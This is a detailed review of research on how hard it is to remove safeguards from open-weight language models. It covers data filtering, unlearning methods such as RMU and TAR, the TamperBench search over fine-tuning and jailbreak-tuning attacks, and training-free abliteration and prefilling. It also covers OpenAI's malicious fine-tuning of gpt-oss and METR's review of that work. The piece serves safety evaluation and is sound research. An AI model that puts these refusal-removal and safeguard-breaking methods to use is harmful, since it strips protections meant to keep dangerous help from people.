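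Some attacks need no dangerous data. O'Brien and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning with ordinary Wikipedia articles in place of the biology papers, and this quickly undid circuit breaking. The data for that attack would be free, and an innocent company adapting the model to its own documents might break the safeguard without noticing. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia didn't change the filtered models' biology scores, and mixing Wikipedia text into the biology papers didn't make the main attack stronger.

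The relevance of the training data also matters. A model that trains on questions from the same benchmark, as in the experiments by Rosati and colleagues, can learn the style of the test along with the subject, and a real attacker has no test questions to train on. O'Brien and colleagues checked for part of this effect by training their models on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents with the dangerous biology removed. Scores on the harder WMDP questions rose by only two points, so practice with the format doesn't explain much, though practice with questions by the same writers on the same topics could still help more.

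Data quality is hard to judge. In a separate experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model rewrite the biology papers to contain false information, hoping that training on them would confuse the models. Instead, the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspects that biology-sounding text helped the models guess well. If that's right, a higher score after an attack doesn't always mean that the model has learned something useful to an attacker.

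Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether obtaining data is a meaningful bottleneck. O'Brien and colleagues also say researchers don't understand how the effort spent on a dataset affects the attack. Testers could study this without using dangerous material by giving amateurs and experts the same budget to collect papers on a harmless topic and comparing the resulting attacks. Until someone does this, a developer shouldn't add $200,000 to the cost of an attack just because a similar dataset once cost that much.

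### Does a bigger model take more to restore?

*Deep Ignorance* tested a single model size, so it can't show whether filtering works better or worse as models grow. Several other studies have trained small models from scratch to see how much fine-tuning it takes to restore knowledge that the developer removed. They mostly measure loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token, and stop fine-tuning when the attacked model's loss matches that of a model with nothing removed. Because they record when the attack succeeds, they come much closer to measuring the smallest sufficient attack than the table of past budgets does.

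Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, removing either whole medical documents or only the medical words and phrases from the training data. They also tried RMU, an unlearning method that uses random noise. They then fine-tuned every model on PubMed articles, choosing the learning rate that restored its medical knowledge fastest.

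At the largest size, restoring the model with whole documents removed took 1.5 times as many tokens as restoring the RMU model. Replacing individual medical tokens with a blank marker raised this to 13 times. As the models grew, every attack took a smaller share of pre-training compute, and this share fell faster for RMU than for filtering. By this measure, bigger models were easier to restore, but filtering's advantage over unlearning grew.

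In the same study, Rathi and Radford also report a much larger number, a "7000×" slowdown. Their largest filtered model was only as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. The number describes how little medicine the filtered model knew before the attack. It doesn't mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much compute, because an attacker who trains directly on medical text can catch up with far less.

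*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) measured how much fine-tuning it took to restore biology knowledge in a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. After unlearning with RMU, it took 13 million tokens. It took 85 million when only biology articles had been filtered out of the training data, and 92 million when medicine, chemistry and earth science had also been removed. The paper's own method, which confines biology to one part of the network during training and then deletes that part, also required 92 million. It therefore matched strict filtering in tamper resistance and damaged other knowledge less for the same amount of forgetting, but it made training slower.

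A developer can also use more compute to increase the amount an attacker needs. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first suppressed an ability in one model, then trained a second, partly damaged copy to imitate the first model's outputs. The more they damaged the copy, the more training it needed and the better it resisted relearning the ability. Moderate damage was enough to help when removing a language, but arithmetic required considerably more. O'Brien and colleagues note that these experiments used models with up to 500 million weights and attacks of up to 500 steps.

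Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, offer the most encouraging evidence on size. They filtered out medical documents, but after every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of those documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. Their attacker fine-tuned each model on PubMed articles, with whichever learning rate and schedule worked fastest. The table shows how many million tokens the attacker needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed.

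| Weights in the model | Documents filtered | Tokens filtered | Documents filtered, then RMU | Documents filtered, with suppression (DETER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

For document filtering alone, whether bigger models are harder to restore depends on the unit of measurement. In a single experiment, the attacker needed about a quarter fewer tokens for the largest model than for the smallest, but seven times the compute, because each token takes more compute on a bigger model. As a share of pre-training, the attack on the largest model was about a twelfth the size of the attack on the smallest, because the largest model had also trained on more text.

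With suppression, the attacker needed five times as many tokens for the largest model as for the smallest, and about 49 times as much compute. A developer would hope to see this growth, although the attack still shrank as a share of pre-training. Glarou and Jaggi used weaker suppression on the largest model to protect its general ability, so its results aren't perfectly comparable with the others. They also trained only one model for each setting and can't say whether the trend would hold for larger models or for truly dangerous subjects.

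Filtering protected a model of 254 million weights for 85 million tokens in Shilov and colleagues' study, but a model of 224 million weights for only 0.12 million tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's. A token count is hard to interpret without the score the attacker was trying to reach, and a difference in that score is a likely reason for the gap. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model, which set that score in their study, had learned mainly from educational web pages, so their attacker could probably make much of the required improvement just by learning how PubMed articles are written. On questions that tested medical knowledge, the largest suppressed model still did worse than the filtered one at the end of a much longer attack.

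These attacks are also very cheap in absolute terms. At the chip speed and price implied by the *Deep Ignorance* attack, fine-tuning the largest DETER model on 2.09 million tokens would take one H200 about two minutes and cost around 20 cents. If the compute needed kept growing with model size at the same rate, restoring a model a hundred times larger would cost about $700. This extrapolates a long way from four small models, but even if the trend held, a novice with a few months' savings could afford the attack.

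## Searching over attacks

When a run costs between 20 cents and a few hundred dollars, an attacker can afford more than one. The same money buys one very long run or dozens of shorter ones with different settings, data and methods. TAR, the defence that failed when outsiders repeated its creators' own attacks, is useful for comparing these approaches because both groups published what they tried.

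### How TAR's creators tested it

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, built TAR by simulating attacks during training, aiming for weights from which fine-tuning makes little progress. They took a Meta model with 8 billion weights and used an unlearning method to scramble its internal activity on dangerous text. They then trained it for another 750 rounds. In each round, they fine-tuned the model for up to 64 steps, as an attacker would, and checked how the attacked version handled dangerous text. They then adjusted the pre-attack weights so that the next attacked version would be less sure of every word.

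The revised version of their paper has up to 26 simulated attackers instead of the original 28. They use 500 steps by default and differ in learning rate, batch size, data and training method. On the WMDP biology questions, TAR's average score after these attacks was 35%, compared with 65% for the unlearning method RMU and about 70% for the undefended model. But TAR's score on a test of general knowledge had dropped from 67% to 55% before any attack.

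Tamirisa and colleagues found that an earlier version of TAR was weak against an attack that trained on harmless text before moving on to biology, which raised the model's score to 59%. They added a 64-step version of this attack to the rehearsals, and the 500-step version then reached only 30%. Trying many kinds of attack had improved the defence, but this attack was no longer a good test of it, because resistance to an attack the model has rehearsed is weak evidence about attacks it hasn't.

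### How outsiders broke it

Qi and colleagues followed the rules set by TAR's creators and attacked only by fine-tuning. Their runs lasted 1,000 steps, a fifth of the 5,000 that TAR had supposedly withstood, so longer training doesn't explain their success. The table lists what they changed and the scores on WMDP biology questions, where guessing gets 25%.

| Change to the test | Result |
|---|---|
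| Repeating three of the original attacks five times each, with the data in a different order | The best run of each attack scored over 60%. The creators had reported two complete failures and one score of about 45% |
| Using standard training software instead of the creators' own | Attacks succeeded more consistently |
| Raising the learning rate more slowly at the start and lowering it later | An attack that had sometimes failed became reliable |
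| Using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning | The attack largely succeeded, as the creators had also found |
| Training on harmless text | Most of the lost score came back |
| Asking the questions in the model's normal chat format | An early TAR model went from 25% to over 45% with no fine-tuning |

Qi and colleagues changed the learning rate after plotting the progress of a failed attack on TAR. The first few steps had made enormous changes to the weights, which probably wrecked the model, and a gentler start avoided the damage. Thousands of extra steps might have achieved less than this change. An attack designed around a particular defence, as this one was, is called an adaptive attack.

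The result with harmless text also shows that TAR hadn't removed the knowledge, since a model can't relearn biology from text that doesn't contain it. The same was true of Representation Noising, which lost much of its protection after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples.

Qi and colleagues also objected to how TAR's creators had counted and averaged their attacks. Of the 28 attackers, 20 used the same basic method on the same dataset with different settings, and only two used LoRA, which worked. Suppose the two LoRA attacks score 70% and the other 26 score 25%. The average is 28%, which makes the defence look solid even though anyone who uses LoRA can break it. Adding more near-copies of the failed attacks would lower the average further without making the model any safer.

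They don't expect defenders to resist every possible attack, and they count protection against accidental damage from ordinary fine-tuning as progress. But they conclude that defenders should say exactly which changes to the weights their claim covers. Testers should then search that whole space with adaptive attacks and report the worst result. For example, if the threat model allows attackers to use LoRA, a defence that LoRA can break should count as a failure.

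### The defenders' reply

Tamirisa and colleagues accepted much of this and traced two of the problems to mistakes. The text they had used to preserve the model's harmless abilities contained a lot of biology. After they cleaned that text and retrained the model, switching to the chat format no longer raised the score. But Qi and colleagues found that the new model often gave garbled answers to innocent questions such as "What is microbiology?"

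The other mistake was that the widely used software that shuffled the training data ignored the random seeds the team had set, so the test attacks presented their data in orders already used in the rehearsals. Once this was corrected, the results of 1,000-step attacks varied from run to run, as Qi and colleagues had said. But the team reports that the model still resisted nearly all 500-step attacks, whatever the order of the data. They add that this was a considerable achievement because TAR's rehearsals had covered only 64 steps. Longer rehearsals also made the protection last longer.

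This is a reasonable defence of the method, but a much smaller claim than the original. Going from 500 to 1,000 probably costs an attacker tens of dollars at most. The revised paper also still reports averages, now over three runs of each attack, while an attacker would keep the best run.

### What longer runs can find

Training for longer can also break defences. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) changed only the length of their attack. They applied six defences to four open-weight models, then fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs at each of three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for complying with a harmful request and for being specific and convincing.

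In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than on release, by 0.37 on average. That count includes increases of any size, so it doesn't by itself mean that every defence collapsed. But on one Llama model at the highest learning rate, all six defended versions finished within 0.013 of the undefended one.

Zloczower and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, based on a survey of 15 defences. Each defence is designed to resist a limited attacker, such as one who takes only a few steps or makes small changes to the weights. Nothing enforces those limits after release, so an attacker can exceed them with enough training. Zloczower and colleagues recommend plotting the attack's success against its length and checking that doubling the length doesn't help, a test from earlier work by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini and colleagues.

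In only one combination of defence and model, VAA on Zephyr, did harmfulness stay low at every measurement and every learning rate. VAA might be a good defence for that model, or it might have a weakness like TAR's that this attack missed. Trying different attacks would be a better way to find out than running the same one for another three passes.

### TamperBench's standard search

Defences are hard to compare when each team chooses its own attacks. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have built few shared tools for testing tampering. Hossain, Tseng and others built *TamperBench* to provide a standard search over attacks.

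The 21 models in its main experiment have between 0.6 and 8 billion weights, and some have added defences. The nine attacks fall into four groups:

- Three attacks fine-tune on openly harmful examples: one with full fine-tuning, one with LoRA and one in French.
- Three use jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model to comply when a request comes with a particular framing.
- Two train on ordinary book text, to imitate a user who breaks the safeguards by accident.
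- One leaves the weights alone and interferes with the model's internal representation of the prompt.

*TamperBench* runs 40 trials per model for each of the eight fine-tuning attacks, for a total of 6,720 runs. The trials vary the learning rate over a thousandfold range, the training length from 16 to 1,024 steps, and a few other settings. The search software picks new settings based on earlier results, so it runs more trials where attacks are working. The ninth attack uses one fixed setting because each run takes seven to eight times as much compute.

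Every model reached a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. In a smaller trial with larger models, one with 70 billion weights scored 0.93 after LoRA fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples. The smallest models scored somewhat lower, but they refused about as rarely as the larger ones. Their harmful answers were less specific and convincing, so the lower scores reflect less ability rather than better safeguards.

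One version of jailbreak-tuning was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models. A tester who used only that attack would have missed the worst result for the other seven, but probably not by much, because its average score of 0.84 was close to the averages for full fine-tuning (0.82) and LoRA (0.81). Almost any competent attack is therefore enough to test an ordinary refusal-trained model. Trying several attacks matters more when a model has a defence that blocks the most obvious one.

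Searching over more settings doesn't always improve an attack. In a side experiment on an 8-billion-weight Llama model, letting the search try two more optimisers (the algorithms that turn training results into weight changes) didn't help. Increasing the data from 64 harmful examples to 3,000 raised the best score from about 0.63 to 0.70.

### Why the attacked model must stay useful

Fine-tuning can make a model agree to anything while destroying its ability to help. *TamperBench* therefore applies a utility constraint, which limits how much general ability an attack may cost. Let $H(a)$ be the model's harmfulness after attack $a$, $U(a)$ its accuracy on a test of general ability, and $U_0$ its accuracy before the attack. The worst case is then

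$$\max_a H(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(a) \ge 0.9\,U_0.$$

The model can lose at most 10% of its original accuracy. Qwen3-8B answered 59% of the general questions correctly before the attack, so it has to stay above about 53%. Without this limit, when the search optimized only for harmfulness using full fine-tuning, the chosen attack reduced its accuracy to 18%. That isn't far above guessing, since the questions have up to ten answer choices. Such a model might readily comply with a request to design a weapon, but its design probably wouldn't work.

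The utility constraint also affects how defences are judged. Some defences, which Zloczower and colleagues call self-destruction defences, let an attacker train away the refusals but try to make the model useless in the process. Without the constraint, these would count as failures even when they worked as intended.

But a strict limit can hide real danger. An attacker who wants help with biology may not care if the model forgets history, and can keep an undamaged copy for everything else. *TamperBench* acknowledges that a successful attack doesn't always have to preserve general ability, and uses the limit mainly to guard against misleading harmfulness scores. Testers could publish the worst score with and without the limit, or measure usefulness on the subject the attacker cares about.

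The limit is also rather noisy. *TamperBench* measures accuracy on only 140 questions, so a model that starts at 45% breaks the limit if it gets seven fewer questions right. The published TAR model, which starts at 18%, breaks it with only three fewer. A few wrong answers due to chance could therefore rule out a dangerous attack on TAR and make its safeguards look stronger than they are.

TAR had one of the few good results, lowering the worst-case harmfulness of its Llama model by 0.12. But that model's accuracy on the general questions was only 18% before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the gap comes from the model's failure to answer in the requested format, but even with more lenient marking it scored only 24%.

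### A defence tuned to a weak attack

Several defences were designed for weaker attackers, so *TamperBench* also tests two of these defences against a weaker attack. This attack lasts at most 64 steps, and 2% of its data is harmful. With batches of 16, that comes to about 20 harmful examples.

The experiment first runs 40 trials on the undefended model to find the most effective version of this weak attack. It then tunes each defence to resist that version as well as possible. After that, it runs new searches for both the weak attack and the full LoRA attack against each tuned defence.

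The best result came from Booster, a defence that tries to reduce how much the model learns from each harmful step. Tuning Booster cut harmfulness after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. Against the full attack, every version of both defences, tuned or not, left harmfulness at 0.82 or higher.

The 0.07 is a real achievement because a company that sells a fine-tuning service could use such a defence if it can keep customers to short runs and filter out most harmful data. Someone who downloads the weights faces neither restriction. The model would have looked almost completely safe if it had been tested only against the weak attack.

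*TamperBench* also tested seven defences on three models, using the settings from each defence's original paper, and no defence withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Two of the defences reduced the Llama models' general accuracy below 10% without preventing most of the harmful behaviour.

### Attacks that need no training

All the attacks on TAR and Booster so far involve fine-tuning, because both defenses were designed to resist it. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried two lower-effort methods that require no training: abliteration, which edits the weights directly to suppress refusals, and prefilling, which supplies the opening words of the model's answer.

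They tested TAR and SEAM, a self-destruction defence, on models of several sizes and families. The attacks raised success rates from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on an 8-billion-weight Llama model before and after abliteration.

| Test | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13 → 85 | 2 → 73 | 5 → 26 |
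| AdvBench | 5 → 97 | 0 → 96 | 4 → 62 |
| HarmBench | 7 → 97 | 1 → 93 | 29 → 33 |

SEAM offers almost no protection here. TAR does better, but its results are inconsistent. Its HarmBench figure is 33% here but 77% elsewhere in the paper, and its BeaverTails figure is 26% here but 83% in a separate experiment. In that experiment, TAR reduced the success of a fine-tuning attack from 77% to 50%, so it was better at resisting the attack it had been trained to resist.

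Kuo and colleagues then built a defence that trains a model to resist abliteration. It lowered that attack's success rate from 99% to 65% but did nothing against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR gave some protection against both, with attack success rates of 67% for abliteration and 43% for fine-tuning. Defences seem to cover roughly the kinds of attack included in their training, which is the best reason for testers to use other kinds.

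The TAR paper claims resistance only to fine-tuning and excludes jailbreaks, so these attacks fall outside its claim. Kuo and colleagues also used the version of TAR that protects refusals, for which the original paper had reported only a modest benefit. But someone with the weights can use attacks outside the paper's threat model, and will probably try the easiest method first.

Training-free attacks can bring out only what a model already knows, so they should be much less effective against data filtering than against refusal training. If a defence has suppressed knowledge through unlearning, an attacker may still need to fine-tune the model, since prompts recovered almost nothing in Che and colleagues' comparison.

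*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, found that similar training-free methods greatly increased harmful answers from three other open-weight models. One of these models had received safety training during pre-training. The paper recommends testing models at three levels before release: prompts, internal activity and weights.

### Dividing a fixed budget

If every run has the same batch size and sequence length, testers can divide a fixed training budget in three ways:

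$$\text{total steps} = \text{kinds of attack} \times \text{settings per kind} \times \text{steps per run}.$$

None of these studies compares the options at equal effort, but together they support a rough rule of **trying different kinds of attack first, then different settings of the promising ones, and saving the longest runs for attacks that are still improving**. A different kind of attack can expose a weakness that no amount of the same training would, as abliteration did with SEAM. Changing the settings can fix an attack that fails for a trivial reason, as with TAR's first few steps. A longer run helps when the attack is making slow progress or the defence has held only for a limited time.

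As an exception to the rule, each kind of attack needs at least one long run, even if the short ones look hopeless. TAR's resistance stayed flat for about 500 steps and then became unreliable, so a tester who dropped every attack that showed no progress after 200 steps would have dropped all the ones that were about to work.

Suppose the company that made Heron, the invented model from earlier, can pay for 40,000 steps. It could first try five kinds of attack, giving each ten 200-step runs at different settings and one 2,000-step run, which uses half the budget. Repeating the best 2,000-step attack four times with the data reshuffled takes another 8,000 steps, and running it once for twice as long takes 4,000. The last 8,000 steps go to an adaptive attack, which the testers design after studying why the others failed.

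Based on the price of the *Deep Ignorance* attack, computing for the whole programme would cost about $800. The adaptive attack is the most expensive part because it needs someone who understands the defence. Training-free attacks use no training steps, so the company should run them first.

### Is a thorough search affordable?

Qi and colleagues admit that testers can't cover all possible fine-tuning settings or list every way of wording a question. Defenders can reasonably complain that critics can always name one more attack.

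A search like *TamperBench*'s is cheaper than one might expect from the number of runs. For one model, 320 runs of at most 1,024 steps total at most about 328,000 steps. The maximum batch and sequence sizes match those of the *Deep Ignorance* attack, so training for a model with 7 or 8 billion weights should cost no more than about $7,000, plus the cost of testing each result. Many runs are much shorter than the maximum, so the actual training cost is probably well below that.

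The complaint is more serious for larger models, since the same search on a model with 700 billion weights could cost around $700,000. A single expensive kind of attack can also use up the budget. If *TamperBench* had given its ninth attack 40 trials per model, that attack would have cost nearly as much as the other eight together.

Testers can greatly reduce their effort by learning which settings work. The full abliteration search by Kuo and colleagues tried 96 settings and counted a request as successful if any of them worked. Ten settings, chosen for their success on a separate set of requests, achieved on average 85% of the full search's success rate. Finding those ten still required trying the others once, but testers could reuse the ten in many later tests if the same settings work on similar models.

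However, keeping several settings mattered. Against SEAM on HarmBench, the single best setting from the separate requests succeeded only 8% of the time, while the best five together reached 90%.

Testers can also stop as soon as a realistic attack succeeds, so only a defence that keeps withstanding attacks needs the full search. Few current defences would last that long, and the developer of one that did would have a good reason to pay for the rest of the search.

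The complaint is weaker still because the developer is competing with the combined search of all attackers. A single attacker may lack the resources to search a large open model exhaustively, but thousands of people can each try a few attacks after its release. They don't have to coordinate, and anyone who succeeds can publish the altered weights.

Some attacks will still be too expensive to run. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of defences against jailbreaks, handles this well. It reports only results from attackers who know the defence, and it states openly that an adaptive attack on one defence was beyond the budget. A developer who can't afford to sweep an expensive attack on a large model can likewise disclose this and leave that attack out of the claim.

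## Training a model to be dangerous: the gpt-oss case

OpenAI had the resources for a larger attack than most researchers could run. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models it released in August 2025, to be as dangerous as it could, a process the paper calls malicious fine-tuning (MFT). The paper is the fullest published account of a developer attacking its own model before releasing the weights.

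### The assumed attacker

The simulated attacker is technically skilled, has strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, can collect specialised data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time. But it lacks the expertise and compute to train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

The assumption about compute is weaker than it seems. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the original training run at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At $3 per GPU-hour, that comes to $6.3 million, which is within the assumed seven-figure range. An attacker near the top of that range could rent enough chips to repeat the run, so the main obstacles would be know-how, data and the cost of failed attempts. At the bottom of the range, $1 million buys about 333,000 GPU-hours, which is 16% of the original run and nearly 10,000 times what the *Deep Ignorance* attack used.

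Wallace and colleagues also used the reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. Few outside attackers would have a system as good, and one would be hard to buy.

### Removing refusals and raising ability

One of the attack's two aims was to remove refusals. The team trained the model further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with minor adjustments to the settings, the model kept its score on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions.

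OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss separately for biology and cybersecurity to raise its ability in each. They left out AI self-improvement, the third risk OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was far from dangerous in that area and they doubted that a little more training would change this.

For biology, the model learned to search the web while it reasoned. It was trained on public datasets, OpenAI's own data and newly generated exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Wallace and colleagues note that a novice probably couldn't have assembled some of this data, so the result helps set an upper limit on what a novice could achieve alone.

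The table compares the attacked model with others on OpenAI's four biology tests. The other open models are DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Compared with OpenAI o3 | Compared with open rivals | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (things specialists rarely write down) | One point ahead | About level with Kimi K2 | Above the 80th percentile |
| Long answers about biological threats | Behind | No clear difference | Ahead |
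| ProtocolQA (mistakes in published lab procedures) | Behind | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek | Behind |
| TroubleshootingBench (mistakes in unpublished procedures) | Behind | Clearly ahead | Behind |

The released model scored zero on the long answers because it refused to give them. According to Wallace and colleagues, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Those are probably the easiest parts of the attack to copy, so an attacker with much less money might achieve most of OpenAI's improvement.

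The cybersecurity training used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. After this training, the model's scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. On five harder exercises that simulate an attack on a whole network, every model scored zero without hints.

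The original model never refused these cybersecurity tasks, so removing refusals couldn't help. Access to a browser rarely helped either. Most failures happened because the model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches too early, and had little to do with security knowledge. OpenAI had already trained it extensively in the general skills needed to avoid these mistakes, so the team wasn't surprised that training on a few hundred security puzzles added so little.

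### More computing at the time of use

An attacker can also use compute when running the model, to let it reason for longer or make more attempts at the same problem. A test that allows one quick answer per question may underestimate what a patient attacker could get, so the attack budget should include this inference compute as well as training compute.

Wallace and colleagues used the model's highest reasoning setting throughout. They then had the model answer each multiple-choice biology question several times and took the most common answer, but this didn't raise the score. Voting helps on a question only when the right answer is the model's most common one. If a model picks the right answer 40% of the time and one wrong answer 50% of the time, a large enough vote will almost always select the wrong answer.

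In cybersecurity, they let the model propose several next actions and choose among them, which helped only slightly. Repeated attempts were more promising, because a solver can tell when it has found the hidden text. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

OpenAI's main cybersecurity score allowed gpt-oss 12 attempts per challenge. Extrapolating from its results, the team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt, going from 12 attempts to 367 raises its chance of success from 11% to 97.5%. The team thinks a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for weaknesses, but that so many on a live system would probably attract attention.

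Extra inference compute did help in cybersecurity, though slowly, and the evidence that it doesn't help in biology is narrow. METR, a nonprofit that reviewed the study's methods, had asked for graphs showing how scores change with more inference compute, and it notes that OpenAI provided the biology graph for only one test, which was multiple choice. Voting is harder to apply to ProtocolQA, where the model writes its own answers. Wallace and colleagues say that having another model pick the best of many answers might have raised scores. A reviewer suggested applying a similar method to every test, but OpenAI expected little benefit from rerunning them all. OpenAI may have been right, but the extra runs were worth doing on ProtocolQA because it mattered so much to the release decision.

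### The release rule

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune it to reach "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity. In biology, High means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High, and the company decided that the release would not significantly advance open models' abilities in biology. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release the model, so OpenAI may not have set a fixed pass mark.

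The argument about High capability relied heavily on o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below that level. If $M$ is a model's score and $T$ is the threshold for High,

$$M(\text{attacked gpt-oss}) \le M(\text{o3}) < T.$$

In cybersecurity this is fairly convincing, because OpenAI considered o3 well below High. In biology the margins were thin. The nonprofit SecureBio ran four further biology tests and found that the attacked model did about as well as o3 on average. METR points out that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests except ProtocolQA. A few weeks before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI had begun treating another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

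OpenAI didn't fine-tune the open rivals it compared with gpt-oss, so the study underestimates what attackers could do with them. This strengthens OpenAI's conclusion, because if an ordinary Kimi K2 roughly matches a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss, a maliciously fine-tuned Kimi K2 would probably do better. The missing tests matter more to anyone who wants to know how dangerous open models already were.

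The result of a rule that compares a model with its rivals can also change when the model itself hasn't. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and the attacked gpt-oss scored 3 to 5 points higher on SecureBio's tests. Other companies then released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which OpenAI added to the comparison and found competitive with the attacked gpt-oss. This strengthened the case for release within weeks, although gpt-oss was no less dangerous than before.

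Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could bring open models to High capability. OpenAI's separate test for High capability gives some protection against this, but a developer that only compared its model with rival models would lack that protection.

### What the attack left out

The seven-figure budget is what the imagined attacker could spend. Wallace and colleagues don't say what OpenAI spent, so the real figure might have been $50,000 or $5 million. They also omit the number of training steps and the size of every training set except the 264 cybersecurity challenges. According to the model card, OpenAI had marked cost estimates for follow-up.

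OpenAI shared only general details of its method because it didn't want to help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold datasets and working instructions, but an attacker would learn very little from the total GPU-hours. Without that total, nobody can fill in B in the claim that attackers spending at most B failed to make gpt-oss dangerous.

Wallace and colleagues also tried a fairly narrow set of attacks. They spent nearly all their effort on reinforcement learning and only briefly tried supervised fine-tuning for cybersecurity. They didn't train the model on a large amount of new biology text, even though OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the original training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. They admit that putting the filtered documents back might have raised the scores further.

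Some evidence suggests that restoring the biology data filtered out of gpt-oss's training wouldn't help much. OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained without the same filtering, did about as well as gpt-oss on general tests, and it was no better at biology after both models had been trained not to refuse. But two models can differ in many other ways, and this comparison provides little evidence about the most hazardous documents, which the filters were meant to remove altogether. The browser is a better reason not to worry about the missing data. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtered models answered well when they could read the relevant research, and a model that can search the web may be able to find it.

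In cybersecurity, the software around the model was probably the weakest part of the attack. Wallace and colleagues gave the model basic tools, but they cite earlier work in which better software helped models keep track of a long task and delegate parts of it. That might fix some of the failures they saw, such as the model giving up too early.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods before the release. In October 2025, METR published an account of its part. It had received an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial attack on o4-mini, and the reviewers had a one-hour meeting with the researchers. OpenAI then attacked gpt-oss with their advice in mind. METR didn't run the attack, and OpenAI didn't ask it whether to release the model.

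METR made 17 recommendations and called six urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine, though METR's table adds up to eight. By METR's count, OpenAI adopted five of the seven recommendations for strengthening the attack but only two of the six for additional tests. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all reviewers.

One of METR's recommendations was to train the model on data more like ProtocolQA, the test o3 had failed. In response, OpenAI added procedures to the training data into which o3 had deliberately inserted mistakes. The attacked model still fell short of the experts, and this failure is much more informative because the model had practiced that kind of problem.

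OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. A company with a release date needs some limit, but this one probably ruled out ideas such as hiring biologists to write a large new dataset, which a seven-figure budget could pay for.

METR also asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for High capability, and considers this the one urgent request that OpenAI only partly met. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It didn't tell METR what they were or how it had chosen or registered them, so outsiders can't check whether gpt-oss passed easily or narrowly.

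Even the published expert baseline for ProtocolQA is described inconsistently. The paper describes 54% as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, while the model card calls it the experts' consensus score and gives the median as 42%. The model card reports that every model scored below both figures, so the result doesn't depend on which description is right. But if a later model scored 48%, it would beat the median expert and fall short of the 54% baseline, and readers wouldn't know whether OpenAI considered that a pass.

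METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. That reference concerned how OpenAI had responded to the request for clear criteria. The published review still criticises OpenAI on this point, so OpenAI didn't block everything unwelcome, but readers have to trust METR that nothing more important is missing.

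### A firm that retrains the model and publishes it

METR mentions a case that the study excluded. A well-meaning biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss at large scale to make it better at research, then publish the new weights for others to build on. The start-up may have more money, better data and more expertise than the attacker OpenAI imagined. A malicious user could then download its model and remove any remaining refusals.

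If the start-up spent $15 million, the second person gets the benefit of a $15 million attack for almost nothing. OpenAI's test doesn't cover this, because it limits the attacker to a seven-figure budget and measures only what that attacker could do alone. It also left out further training on a large amount of biology text, which a biology company might well choose.

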